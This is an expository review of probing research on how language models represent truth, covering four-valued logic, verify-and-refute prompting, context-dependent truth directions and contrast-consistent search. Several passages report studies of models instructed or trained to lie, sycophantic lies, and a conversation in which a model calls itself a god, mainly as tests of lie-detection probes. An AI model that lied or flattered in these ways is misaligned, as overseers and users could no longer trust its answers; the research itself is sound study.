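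The difference simplifies the truth order by ranking pairs that the truth order leaves unranked. For example, the difference is 0.3 for (0.9, 0.6) and 0.2 for (0.4, 0.2), but the truth order does not rank these pairs because the first has more evidence both for and against. Even in the truth order, gaining truth and losing falsity are the same kind of change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generalized Truth Values and Multilattices* describes a system of 16 values that orders truth and falsity separately. Each value is a set of Belnap's four values, and a central server could use these sets to record conflicting reports from several of Belnap's computers.

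A system that scores evidence for and evidence against separately can look like a single axis on well-established facts. Carnielli, Frade and Rodrigues (2024), in *Analytic proofs for logics of evidence and truth*, treat evidence as weaker than truth and let evidence for and against a claim vary independently. They also mark claims on which the evidence is conclusive. Classical logic applies to these claims, so either the claim or its negation holds, but not both. The evidence is conclusive for most of Marks and Tegmark's uncontroversial statements, so they are poorly suited to revealing a second score.

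A name without a referent, such as the name of an invented place, does not always produce a gap. Běhounek and colleagues allow statements about things that don't exist to take any of the four values. For instance, a round square is both round and not round. Their logic treats existence as a separate property with its own symbol, and a claim that something exists is always either true or false, never both or neither. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's "neither" probe may have learned to detect invented names, in which case it could be tracking something closer to this existence property than to a gap.

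### Probabilities that need not sum to one

The rule that the probabilities of a claim and its negation sum to one follows from the equation

$$P(p \vee \neg p) = P(p) + P(\neg p) - P(p \wedge \neg p).$$

In classical logic, "p or not p" is certain and "p and not p" is impossible, so the equation's left side is 1 and its last term is 0. Belnap–Dunn logic guarantees neither. Bílková and colleagues' 2024 paper keeps the equation but drops those two requirements. Its probabilities measure how certain someone is given the available information, not how likely an event is to happen.

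Suppose ten equally trusted documents bear on whether a bridge is safe:

| What a document contains | Documents |
|---|---|
| only evidence that the bridge is safe | 2 |
| only evidence that it is not safe | 5 |
| both | 2 |
| neither | 1 |

Four of the ten documents support the claim and seven support its negation, so the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.7, which sum to 1.1. The equation still holds, because nine documents support at least one side and two support both, and 0.9 = 0.4 + 0.7 − 0.2. In general, the sum is one plus the share of documents that support both sides minus the share that support neither.

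The two probabilities can therefore sum to one even when there are gaps and gluts. Suppose that, of ten documents, three support only safety, three support only its negation, two support both and two support neither. Each probability is then 0.5, so the sum is one despite the two gluts and two gaps. Some methods for training probes require the two scores to sum to one, which imposes a law of classical logic on the results.

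These probabilities also differ from the degrees of evidence above, where the pairs for two claims determine the pair for "both claims". The probabilities of two claims don't determine the probability that both are true. In a fair coin toss, "heads" and "tails" each have a probability of 0.5, but "heads and tails" has a probability of 0 and "heads and heads" has a probability of 0.5. The rule for "and", which takes the smaller number, would give 0.5 in both cases.

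### Denial as a basic act

Someone can deny that Paris is in Japan, or assert that Paris is not in Japan. Logicians usually treat the denial as just an assertion of the negation. Bilateralism, which the philosopher Ian Rumfitt defended in 2000, treats denial as being as basic as assertion. On this view, understanding a claim requires knowing when to deny it as well as when to assert it.

Blasio (2022), in *Revisiting the Dunn-Belnap logic*, replaces the four truth values with the attitudes of accepting and rejecting. A person can accept a claim, reject it, do both or do neither, so there are again four combinations. Blasio objects that Belnap's definition of a valid argument depends only on what people accept, and sets out alternatives that also use rejection. One requires people to accept the conclusion whenever they do not reject any of the premises. By that standard, a claim does not follow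 from itself if someone neither accepts nor rejects it.

The same distinction applies to probes. A "false" probe measures something like the denial of the sentence the model has just read, while a "true" probe applied to the negated sentence measures something like the assertion of the negation. If the scores follow Belnap–Dunn logic, the "false" score for "Paris is in Japan" should equal the "true" score for "Paris is not in Japan", and the "true" score for the first should equal the "false" score for the second. This is a weaker requirement than negation consistency, under which the "true" scores of a statement and its negation should sum to 1. The Staakess statement and its negation both have the pair (0.1, 0.1), so they meet the weaker requirement, but their "true" scores sum to only 0.2.

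### Asking a model to verify and to refute

Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026) apply bilateralism to language models' answers in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, which extends their 2025 work. In one prompt, they ask a model to verify a claim and finish with "VERIFIED" or "CANNOT VERIFY". In a separate prompt, they ask it to refute the same claim and finish with "REFUTED" or "CANNOT REFUTE". They sample each answer several times and take the majority. A claim that the model verifies and does not refute counts as true, and one that it refutes and does not verify counts as false. A claim that it both verifies and refutes is a glut, and one that it neither verifies nor refutes is a gap. The method abstains on gluts and gaps.

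They tested six GPT, Claude and Llama models from 2024 and 2025, three large and three small. The claims were answers to 400 questions from each of two benchmarks, GPQA and SimpleQA, and half the answers were correct. For comparison, the models also judged each answer simply as true or false. The table gives macro-F1, which averages how well a method identifies correct answers and how well it identifies incorrect ones. A perfect method scores 1. Coverage is the share of claims on which the two-prompt method did not abstain.

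| Benchmark | Models | Macro-F1, one prompt | Macro-F1, two prompts | Coverage, two prompts | Gluts | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | large | 0.633 | 0.699 | 59% | 30% | 11% |
| GPQA | small | 0.559 | 0.608 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| SimpleQA | large | 0.657 | 0.736 | 58% | 31% | 11% |
| SimpleQA | small | 0.570 | 0.624 | 50% | 30% | 20% |

On average, using two prompts raised macro-F1 by about 6 points and lowered coverage by about 46 points. The scores are not directly comparable, because the two-prompt method skips nearly half the claims and the one-prompt method must judge them all. Macro-F1 is close to accuracy on balanced data like these, so we can use it to estimate how accurate the two-prompt method would be if it guessed at random instead of abstaining. Its accuracy would be about 62%, 55%, 64% and 56% in the four rows, slightly below the one-prompt scores.

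The method therefore helps by identifying claims on which the model's judgement is unreliable. Allen and colleagues also present the improvement as empirical support for Rumfitt's view that denial is basic. The comparison does not support so strong a conclusion, because a good confidence score could improve accuracy in the same way, by skipping doubtful claims.

The rates of gluts and gaps varied greatly between model families. In an analysis of SimpleQA by topic, with one of the three prompting styles, the GPT models produced gluts for 59% of claims and gaps for about 0.1%. The Claude models produced gluts for about 20% and gaps for about 30%. The Llama models produced gluts for 53%. The average glut rate across these families is about 44%, well above the roughly 31% across all three prompting styles, so the wording of the prompt probably affects the result. A model that tends to comply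 with requests might also produce a glut by arguing for each side when prompted to.

These gaps don't always mean that a model lacks evidence, either. In an example from Allen and colleagues, a model could neither verify nor refute that the discovery of America occurred in 1492, because perspectives differ on who discovered it. Conflicting reports should produce a glut on Belnap's definition, but the method records a gap whether "CANNOT VERIFY" means that the model has no relevant information or that the information is mixed.

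### The medication example

Allen and colleagues also used a model's answers in a program that reasons with a close relative of Belnap–Dunn logic. They gave the program a database of 28 rules and 200 facts about medicines, and deliberately made some of the rules wrong. One of these was the rule that benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives that includes Valium, are not addictive. The program drew 712 new conclusions, and GPT-4o tried to verify and to refute each one.

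The program found 92 gluts and two gaps. In 25 of the gluts, it had concluded that an opioid was not addictive and GPT-4o had refuted this. Another 11 concerned the safety of beta-blockers for people with asthma. A classical reasoner could have derived anything from these contradictions, but this program could continue using its other conclusions, and a human reviewer could use the gluts to see where to look for errors.

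These gluts are conflicts between the database and the model. For Valium, GPT-4o could not verify the claim that the drug was non-addictive but could refute it, and those two answers are consistent. The example therefore shows how paraconsistent logic keeps a contradiction between two sources from spreading, but it is not evidence that a model holds contradictory assessments of its own.

### From answers to activations

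Belnap's values describe a body of reports, and conflicting reports from one model do not show that its activations contain separate features for "true" and "false". Suppose a model has only a single truth score between 0 and 1, and prompts set the thresholds at which it verifies or refutes a claim. If it verifies claims that score above 0.4 and refutes claims that score below 0.6, it will do both for a claim at 0.5, which is a glut. If the thresholds are swapped, it will do neither, which is a gap.

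The GPT models' answers, with many gluts and almost no gaps, fit the first pair of thresholds. The Claude models produced both gluts and gaps, which a single fixed pair could not do. However, the Claude figures combine two models, and the thresholds may also vary from claim to claim, so these results do not rule out a single axis. Answers that never conflicted would not establish a single axis either, because a model could represent evidence for and against a claim separately, then base both answers on whichever was stronger.

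A better test would vary the evidence and measure the activations. Researchers could give a model a document that supports an unfamiliar claim, then add an equally credible document that contradicts it. If the model has a single axis, the second document should move the claim's activation back towards the midpoint, where it was before the model read either document. If the model has separate features for truth and falsehood, both should be active, and the claim's activation should differ from that of a claim with no evidence.

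## The case that the encoding of truth depends on context

On the context-dependent view, a model has neither a fixed truth axis nor a fixed pair of features for truth and falsehood. The direction that separates true from false depends on the task, the kind of truth and the preceding text. If so, a probe's results apply only to the setting in which researchers trained it, and comparing a claim before and after a model reads documents about it doesn't work, because the directions move while the model reads. The effects of layer, task and instructions that Poulis and colleagues found fit this view.

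### Moving along an axis and turning it

Context can change a probe's score for a statement in two ways. It can change the model's assessment of the statement, which moves the statement along a fixed axis, or it can rotate the axis, so that true statements separate from false ones along a different direction. Only rotation is evidence against a fixed axis, since any competent reader revises some judgements given new text.

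Suppose that true statements lie at (2, 0) and false ones at (−2, 0), and a probe scores them along (1, 0). Adding context could then have these effects:

| Effect of context | True statements | False statements | Old probe's scores | New direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (2, 0) | (−2, 0) | 2 and −2 | (4, 0) |
| both ends shift together | (2, 3) | (−2, 3) | 2 and −2 | (4, 0) |
| both ends turn | (0, 2) | (0, −2) | 0 and 0 | (0, 4) |
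| only the false end moves | (2, 0) | (0, −2) | 2 and 0 | (2, 2) |

Any two points can be joined by a line, so every row has a direction from the false group to the true one. Finding a new direction that works in a new context therefore doesn't show that truth and falsehood are still opposites. How the two groups move is more informative. In the second and third rows, they move together and keep a local axis. In the last row, the false group moves while the true group stays in place, which could happen if the model represented truth and falsehood separately.

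A context could also make true and false claims swap positions along the axis. A new probe trained with the original labels would then point along (−4, 0), as if the axis had turned by 180 degrees. If the old probe still correctly classifies facts unrelated to the context, the claims have moved along an unchanged axis.

Reusing a probe instead of training a new one for each prompt wording can reverse the result. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, gave Llama-3.1-8B a secret value, 0 or 1, with instructions to report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu trained probes on conversations with allies and tested whether they could recover the true value in conversations with rivals. Across 14 wordings of the instructions, training a new probe for each wording gave AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, as if some wordings had reversed the model's encoding of truth. A single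 probe trained on a reference wording scored at least 0.875 on all 14. For one wording, the new probe scored 0.080 and the reference probe 0.986, although both had classified every ally conversation correctly.

The instructions require the true value as the answer to an ally and the opposite as the answer to a rival, so training data from ally conversations alone cannot determine whether a probe learns the truth or the required answer. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation recovered the truth perfectly, even at the final layer of a Gemma-2-9B that Jayabahu had trained to lie to rivals. At that layer, probes trained only on ally conversations had an average AUROC of 0.006, an almost complete reversal. The prompt states the secret value, so the successful probes may only be detecting a copy of it. Even so, a reversed probe is not enough to show that a model's truth axis has changed direction.

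### Relevant and irrelevant premises

Schouten and colleagues used Llama 2 and OLMo models to test how probes respond to premises. One dataset describes pictures that the model cannot see, with premises such as "Four children are playing in some water" and conclusions such as "The children are wet". The other pairs answers to school science questions with facts that support them or rule them out. The researchers presented each conclusion alone, after a premise labeled correct in the prompt, and after the same premise labeled incorrect. They also replaced the premise with an unrelated one or with random characters.

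They measured errors relative to the premise effect, which is the change in a conclusion's score when a premise called correct comes before it. If "The children are wet" scores 0.5 alone and 0.9 after the premise about the water, the premise effect is 0.4. If an unrelated premise moves the score from 0.5 to 0.3 or 0.7, the error is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. An error of 1 means irrelevant text moves the score as far as the relevant premise does.

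The table gives results for difference-in-means probes on Llama-2-7B, each at its most accurate layer. The scores are averages for conclusions that the premise supports.

| Dataset | Premises in training | Conclusion alone | Premise called correct | Premise called incorrect | Error, random characters | Error, unrelated premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | no | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
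| Science | yes | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Pictures | no | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 1.10 |
| Pictures | yes | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.73 |

Probes trained without premises still respond to them, so at least part of the axis persists when context is added. But irrelevant text also shifts the probes' scores, by at least half as much as a relevant premise does. The errors near 1 look worse than they are because the premise effect in that row is only 0.1, so even a small disturbance produces a large relative error.

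The picture dataset has a more serious problem. Calling the premise incorrect hardly changes the score, even though the model has no picture to check the premise against. If the prompt says it is incorrect that children are playing in water, there is little reason to think they are wet, yet such conclusions still score 0.79 on average. The probes may be responding to related words, much as probes on negated city statements responded to the association between city and country. On the science questions, where the model has relevant knowledge, calling the premise incorrect removes almost all of the premise's effect. Instruction tuning also made the later layers of OLMo-7B more sensitive to whether the prompt called a premise correct.

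These experiments keep each axis fixed and measure how statements move along it. They cannot show whether the two ends move separately. For each conclusion, Schouten and colleagues ran the probe once on a version ending "is correct" and once on a version ending "is incorrect". They then combined the outputs, $p^+$ and $p^-$, into one score:

$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - p^- + p^+).$$

Swapping the two versions turns $s$ into $1 - s$. The combined score therefore treats the versions as exact opposites, whatever the model does.

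### Conversations that reverse some facts

Lampinen and colleagues report the most dramatic reversals. They first found a factuality direction using science questions with no earlier conversation, then told Gemma 3 27B that it was "opposite day" and showed it two examples of reversed answers. False answers to new questions then scored higher along this direction than true ones. This result is ambiguous in the same way as Jayabahu's ally conversations, because the true answer was also the expected answer in all the data used to find the direction, which could have tracked either. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day examples, labelled by the facts, to that data and used the resulting direction in their main experiments.

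They summarized each set of questions by a margin, which adds up the factual answer's score minus the non-factual answer's score for every question. Besides the conversation about consciousness, they replayed one in which an AI describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. Each conversation made the margin negative for questions on its own topic but not for general science. The accuracy of the model's own answers changed in a similar way:

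| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General science | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not reported | 0% |

The general questions help distinguish answers moving along the axis from the axis itself turning. The old direction still separates true from false answers to these questions after the conversation, so the axis has not turned. The true and false answers about consciousness and chakras have moved along it and swapped ends. This is a serious problem for a lie detector, which would score false answers on those topics as true, but it is compatible with a single, stable axis.

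Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the representations follow a role the model is playing rather than a change in its beliefs. On this reading, the axis represents something like what is true according to the current speaker. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, the scores switched back and forth as the model took each side. Science-fiction stories on similar themes had much weaker effects when the prompt presented them as stories. When the researchers added one exchange to the end of the chakras conversation, in which the user announced an evaluation and the model criticized its earlier replies, the scores moved much of the way back.

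The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and nearly absent in the 4-billion-parameter one, so it may grow with scale. The evidence comes from only a few conversations. The chakras conversation is more convincing than any about a model's consciousness, because the correct answers to some questions about consciousness are open to dispute.

The margin is the difference between two scores, so it cannot reveal a shift that affects both equally. When Lampinen and colleagues plotted the two answers separately, they saw that the answers had swapped places in the consciousness conversation and that all of them had also drifted towards the non-factual end. Because the drift affected all the answers, it more likely comes from a general effect of the conversation on the model's activations than from a gap. A gap, in which support for both "yes" and "no" weakens, would also lower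 both scores.

Experiments that instruct models to lie give weaker evidence of a stable signal. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) told Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B to judge statements truthfully, neutrally or incorrectly. Probes predicted the instructed answer under all three instructions. When the model is told to lie, that answer is the opposite of the truth, so reversing the probe's output predicts the truth. Long and colleagues conclude that one boundary works for all three instructions and that the model preserves the factual signal. However, they trained a separate probe for each instruction, so their results show that the signal is present in each case but don't show that its direction stays the same.

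### How far context turns the direction

Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, directly measured how far context turns the truth direction. They gave four models each statement with and without a relevant passage, and in each case told the model once to support the statement and once to refute it. Subtracting the activation for the false response from the activation for the true one gives one "truth vector" with the passage and one without. The angle between the two vectors shows how far the direction turned.

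The vectors were roughly at right angles in early layers and became more similar in the middle ones. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B, the angle began to fall around layer 9 and was smallest near layer 15. In the smaller Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B, it was smallest between layers 20 and 25. The angle never reached zero, and on some datasets it grew again in later layers. The right angles in early layers may mean little, since probes also classified poorly there and those layers may not yet represent truth.

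Passages that contradicted what the models were likely to know turned the vectors further than passages that agreed with it. In Llama's final layer, contradictory passages turned the vectors 13 to 22 degrees more than five kinds of random or mismatched text did. Agreeing passages turned them between 10 degrees less and about 2 degrees more than those texts did. Four of the five kinds matched the real passage in length, so length alone cannot explain the result.

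The angle may not measure truth, though. For a true statement, the vector is the "support" activation minus the "refute" activation, and for a false one it is the reverse. Relabelling a statement reverses its vectors both with and without context, so the angle between them stays the same. Adarsh and colleagues would therefore have obtained the same angles with randomly assigned truth labels. They measured how context changes the difference between preparing to support a claim and preparing to refute it. Steering along these vectors flips the models' answers, which is equally consistent with both interpretations.

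Their data do make it possible to check whether the two ends move together. They also report relative magnitudes, defined as the squared length of a vector with context divided by its squared length without. They calculate these with context for both responses ($r_{both}$), for the true response only ($r_T$) and for the false response only ($r_F$). Let $s_T$ and $s_F$ be the shifts that context causes in the two ends, and $v$ the vector without context. Multiplying out the squares gives

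$$\frac{s_T \cdot s_F}{|v|^2} = \frac{r_T + r_F - r_{both} - 1}{2}.$$

The result is positive if the ends shift in broadly the same direction and zero if they shift at right angles. For Llama on geographical claims, the three magnitudes are 1.55, 1.61 and 1.18, which gives 0.49. In the final layers of Llama, Mistral and SmolLM, the value ranges from about 0.1 to 0.8 across all eight datasets, so both ends shift partly in the same direction. This shared shift does not change the direction between them. In Qwen, the value lies between about −0.08 and 0.05, so the ends share almost no movement.

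### Rewording the statement

Context can also mean the form of the sentence itself. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered true and false statements by adding typos or extra punctuation, inverting the word order like the *Star Wars* character Yoda, negating them, or translating them into French and Spanish. They trained new probes on each version. A new probe would find the truth axis if it had only rotated, so rotation alone cannot explain a fall in AUROC.

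Probes still performed worse on the reworded statements. For Llama-3.1-8B, their AUROC was at least 0.96 on the original simple statements, and it fell further the more surprising the model found the reworded text. The true and false groups moved closer together, so the axis shortened rather than rotated. A single axis would behave this way if distance from its middle represented confidence. The models' own true-or-false judgements also became less reliable, which suggests that the rewording impaired their assessment of truth as well as its encoding. Some of the decline may have a trivial cause, since enough typos can make it unclear what a sentence claims.

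The decline was steepest for Llama-3.1-70B, the largest model tested, and almost flat for Gemma-3-4B. Translation worsened the probes' performance even though it did not make the text measurably more surprising, but negation had no effect on the non-linear probes. Haller and colleagues conclude, as Bürger and colleagues had argued, that Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed on negated statements because of the trained probes themselves, not the underlying representations.

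### Different tasks, different directions

The strongest claim is that the encoding of truth depends on the task. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven datasets of general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic. Probes transferred well among three sets of factual questions but usually failed on other tasks. In Qwen-2.5-7B, most pairs of probe directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and probes tended to transfer better between tasks whose directions were more similar. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports lower similarities, none above 0.31, across five models and three benchmarks.

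"Orthogonal" overstates some of these results. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, while two random directions in Qwen's 3,584 dimensions would typically have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero. Azizian and colleagues also trained sparse probes, which use only some of the 3,584 numbers, and found that most pairs of probes shared less than 15% of the numbers they used. But when several numbers carry the same signal, a sparse probe may keep only one of them, so two probes can detect the same signal using different numbers.

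The probes also differed from those in most of the other studies because Azizian and colleagues trained them to predict whether the model's own answer to a question was correct. A model that confidently gives a wrong answer may represent that answer as true. To predict such errors, a probe must rely on signs that the model is likely to fail, and these could easily differ between a sum and a question about biology. The results are therefore better evidence that signs of error depend on the task than that the encoding of truth does.

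Even probes trained on six tasks did much worse on the seventh than probes trained on that task. No weighted combination of the six separate directions matched the probe trained on the seventh task, and neither did a more complex network with 16 specialized parts. A probe trained on all seven tasks did nearly as well as the task-specific probes, but so did the sum of the seven separate directions.

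That last result matters for any claim to have found a universal truth direction. Suppose true and false answers lie at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) in one task, and at (0, 1) and (0, −1) in another. The two tasks' truth directions are at right angles, yet a probe along (1, 1) scores every true answer at 1 and every false one at −1. A probe can therefore separate true from false answers in every task it was trained on without its direction corresponding to any single feature of the model.

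### General and specific directions together

Ying and colleagues argue that both sides are partly right. They propose a truthfulness spectrum hypothesis, in which some directions separate true from false in every domain, some in only one, and others in several but not all. A probe trained on one domain may combine all three kinds of direction and so fail on other domains.

They tested the two ends of the spectrum in Llama-3.3-70B. After removing the directions that worked across many domains, they trained a new probe on each domain. These probes still classified their own domain well but were close to chance on the others. To look for directions in between, they erased all the linear information about one kind of truth, such as logical truth, and trained a new probe on each remaining kind. Each probe was perfect on the kind it was trained on and at chance on the erased kind. Some probes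 transferred to the other kinds and some did not, as would be expected if different kinds of truth had overlapping sets of directions.

Ying and colleagues also challenge the use of low cosines as evidence of separate encodings. Ordinary cosine similarity gives all dimensions equal weight, even though activations hardly vary along most of them. They use a version that weights each direction by how much the test activations vary along it:

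$$\cos_{\Sigma}(a, b) = \frac{a^{\top}\Sigma b}{\sqrt{a^{\top}\Sigma a}\,\sqrt{b^{\top}\Sigma b}}.$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the directions of two probes, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of all the test activations. Suppose the directions are (1, 3) and (1, −3), and the activations have a variance of 100 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second. The ordinary cosine is −0.8, so the directions look nearly opposite. The weighted cosine is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9), or 0.83, because the second coordinate, where the probes disagree, barely affects their scores.

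The weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. This is partly expected, because the weighted cosine equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test statements. One of those probes was trained on the same dataset and separates its true and false statements almost perfectly, so any probe with closely matching scores must also do well. The formula shows that low ordinary cosines are poor evidence of separate encodings, but it doesn't explain why some probes agree and others do not. It also doesn't change the failures of transfer that Azizian and colleagues measured directly.

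Later training can also change the geometry. Ying and colleagues compared chat models with their base models. Probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in both the 70- and 8-billion-parameter Llama base models, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the respective chat versions. The Qwen models showed a similar drop only when the researchers constrained the probes more strongly. This suggests that chat training moves sycophantic answers away from other falsehoods in the model's representations, though the probes were far from reliable even in the base models.

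Ying and colleagues, like Azizian and colleagues, trained each probe to separate two classes, so every domain has a local axis by design. Neither study measured whether the true and false ends of this axis moved separately between domains.

One of Ying and colleagues' datasets also raises doubts about what their most general probe represents. Its prompt asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and the researchers count a true statement as the lie because it defies the request. A probe trained on this dataset had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary statements, where chance is 0.5. This is consistent with the probe having learned literal truth with the labels reversed. The most general probe, trained on all the datasets together, did well on both kinds of prompt, so it must rank true statements higher after an ordinary prompt and false ones higher after the request to be dishonest.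 To do this, it must combine truth with information about what the prompt asks for.

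## Negation consistency in unsupervised probing

A probe trained on labelled data can learn the researchers' knowledge instead of the knowledge encoded in the model. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which replaces the labels with the rule that the answer to a clear question cannot be both "yes" and "no". They hoped to recover the model's knowledge even when its answers are false. The rule assumes that truth and falsehood are opposites, which limits what CCS can show about how a model encodes them.

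### How contrast-consistent search works

CCS starts with a set of yes-or-no questions. Adding "Yes" and "No" to each question forms a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The model processes the two texts separately, and the researchers record the activation at the last token of each, $x^+$ for the "Yes" text and $x^-$ for the "No" text.

The most obvious difference between the halves is their last word. To remove it, CCS normalises the halves separately, subtracting the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" half and the average "No" activation from every "No" half. Suppose the first number in an activation records whether the answer is true, and the second records the last word:

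| Text | Activation | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? Yes | (1, 5) | (1, 0) |
| Are cats mammals? No | (−1, −5) | (−1, 0) |
| Are cats reptiles? Yes | (−1, 5) | (−1, 0) |
| Are cats reptiles? No | (1, −5) | (1, 0) |

The "Yes" average is (0, 5) and the "No" average is (0, −5). Subtracting each average from its own group leaves only the truth of the answer. Without this step, a probe could satisfy the consistency rule by labeling every "Yes" true and every "No" false.

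A linear probe then gives each normalised activation a score between 0 and 1, $p(x) = \sigma(\theta^{\top}x + b)$. Training adjusts $\theta$ and $b$ to minimise the sum of two losses, averaged over all the pairs:

$$\begin{aligned}
L_{\text{consistency}} &= \left[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\right]^2\\
L_{\text{confidence}} &= \min\left(p(x^+),\ p(x^-)\right)^2
\end{aligned}$$

The consistency loss is zero when the two scores sum to one. A probe could achieve this by scoring everything 0.5, so the confidence loss pushes the lower score in each pair towards zero. To answer a question, CCS averages its two estimates of the probability of "yes":

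$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[p(x^+) + 1 - p(x^-)\right].$$

A readout above 0.5 means "yes" if the probe is oriented correctly. The losses don't determine the orientation, because a probe with its outputs reversed can satisfy them equally well. Burns and colleagues tried both orientations and reported the higher accuracy.

Burns and colleagues tested six models, including T5 and GPT-J, on ten datasets ranging from film reviews to common-sense reasoning. CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, corrected for bias towards one answer, and 83.7% for logistic regression trained with labels. These averages exclude one model, T0, which had trained on nine of the ten datasets. They also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. UnifiedQA's own accuracy then fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on that model rose slightly,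 from 82.1% to 83.8%. This was early evidence that a model's activations can contain correct answers that its output lacks.

### Ignorance and conflict get the same readout

The two scores in a pair resemble the evidence for and against a claim in Belnap–Dunn logic, so two low scores correspond to a gap and two high ones to a glut. Four pairs of scores show how CCS treats these cases:

| $p(x^+)$ | $p(x^-)$ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total loss | Readout | Logical reading |
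|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.9 | "yes" |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | undecided |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.5 | gap |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 | 0.5 | glut |

For a pair $(a, b)$, the readout is $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}(a - b)$. It keeps the difference $a - b$, which measures truth, and discards the sum $a + b$, which measures information. The readout is therefore 0.5 in each of the last three rows, so a user can't tell ignorance from conflict.

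The consistency loss gives the same penalty to a gap (both scores low) and a glut (both scores high). The confidence loss penalises the glut heavily and the gap hardly at all, and it is zero whenever at least one score is zero, including at (0, 0). Taken alone, it is therefore closer to the law of non-contradiction, which forbids both answers from being true, than to the law of excluded middle, which holds that every statement is either true or false. Burns and colleagues interpret it as the law of excluded middle, but a loss for that law alone would penalise pairs in which both scores are low.

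Their interpretation is correct once consistency holds, because the second score is then $1 - p(x^+)$, and the lower of the two scores can be 0 only if the other is 1. Together, the two losses therefore impose classical logic, which allows no gaps (statements that are neither true nor false) and no gluts (statements that are both).

The original confidence loss also has a slight bias towards gaps. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) point out that the total loss for a probe that gives every text the same score $k$ is lowest at $k = 0.4$, not 0.5. They corrected this by taking the smallest of $p(x^+)$, $p(x^-)$, $1 - p(x^+)$ and $1 - p(x^-)$. With this correction, the gap and the glut in the table both have a total loss of 0.65.

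### One axis by construction

For a linear probe, the consistency rule has a simple geometric meaning. Because $1 - \sigma(z) = \sigma(-z)$, two scores sum to one exactly when

$$\theta^{\top}x^+ + b = -(\theta^{\top}x^- + b).$$

Schouten and Bloem (2025) point out in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* that the two halves of a contrast pair must lie on opposite sides of the plane where the probe scores 0.5, at equal distances from it. This is the single-axis hypothesis stated geometrically. CCS searches for a direction that fits this hypothesis, and can find one even in a model with two separate features.

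Suppose a model has one feature for "true" and another, at right angles to it, for "false". An answer with support activates the first, and an answer with evidence against it activates the second. If the data contain equal numbers of the four kinds of claim, the average of each half is (½, ½), and normalisation subtracts it:

| Evidence on the claim | "Yes" half | "No" half | Normalised halves | Scores along (1, −1) | Scores along (1, 1) |
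|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| for | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (½, −½) and (−½, ½) | 1 and −1 | 0 and 0 |
| against | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (−½, ½) and (½, −½) | −1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| none | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (−½, −½) and (−½, −½) | 0 and 0 | −1 and −1 |
| both | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (½, ½) and (½, ½) | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |

Every pair satisfies the consistency rule perfectly along the direction (1, −1), so CCS would find one truth axis even in a model whose true and false features are at right angles. The direction (1, 1) distinguishes missing evidence from conflicting evidence, but the consistency loss rules it out because the two halves of each pair score alike along it. A low loss is therefore no evidence that the model uses a single axis.

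*Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry, Fallows and colleagues, 2023) shows that CCS answers "yes" whenever $\theta^{\top}(x^+ - x^-)$ is positive, so moving both halves of a contrast pair by the same amount does not change the answer. In one example with T5, the plane where the probe scores 0.5 did not cleanly separate true texts from false ones.

Fry and colleagues also argue against treating the scores as probabilities. On a set of reading-comprehension questions, a probe on UnifiedQA's encoder, which reads the input, gave scores that looked much more confident than those from a probe on its decoder, which writes the output. Yet the encoder probe was right 52.3% of the time and the decoder probe 97.8%. A score near 0.5 therefore doesn't show that a model is unsure.

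### Any yes-or-no property can satisfy the losses

Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to be consistent across negation. Farquhar and colleagues proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can be. Let $h(q)$ be 1 if question $q$ has the property and 0 if it does not, and consider a probe with $p(x^+) = h(q)$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h(q)$. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
L_{\text{consistency}} &= \left[h(q) - (1 - (1 - h(q)))\right]^2 = 0\\
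L_{\text{confidence}} &= \min\left(h(q),\ 1 - h(q)\right)^2 = 0,
\end{aligned}$$

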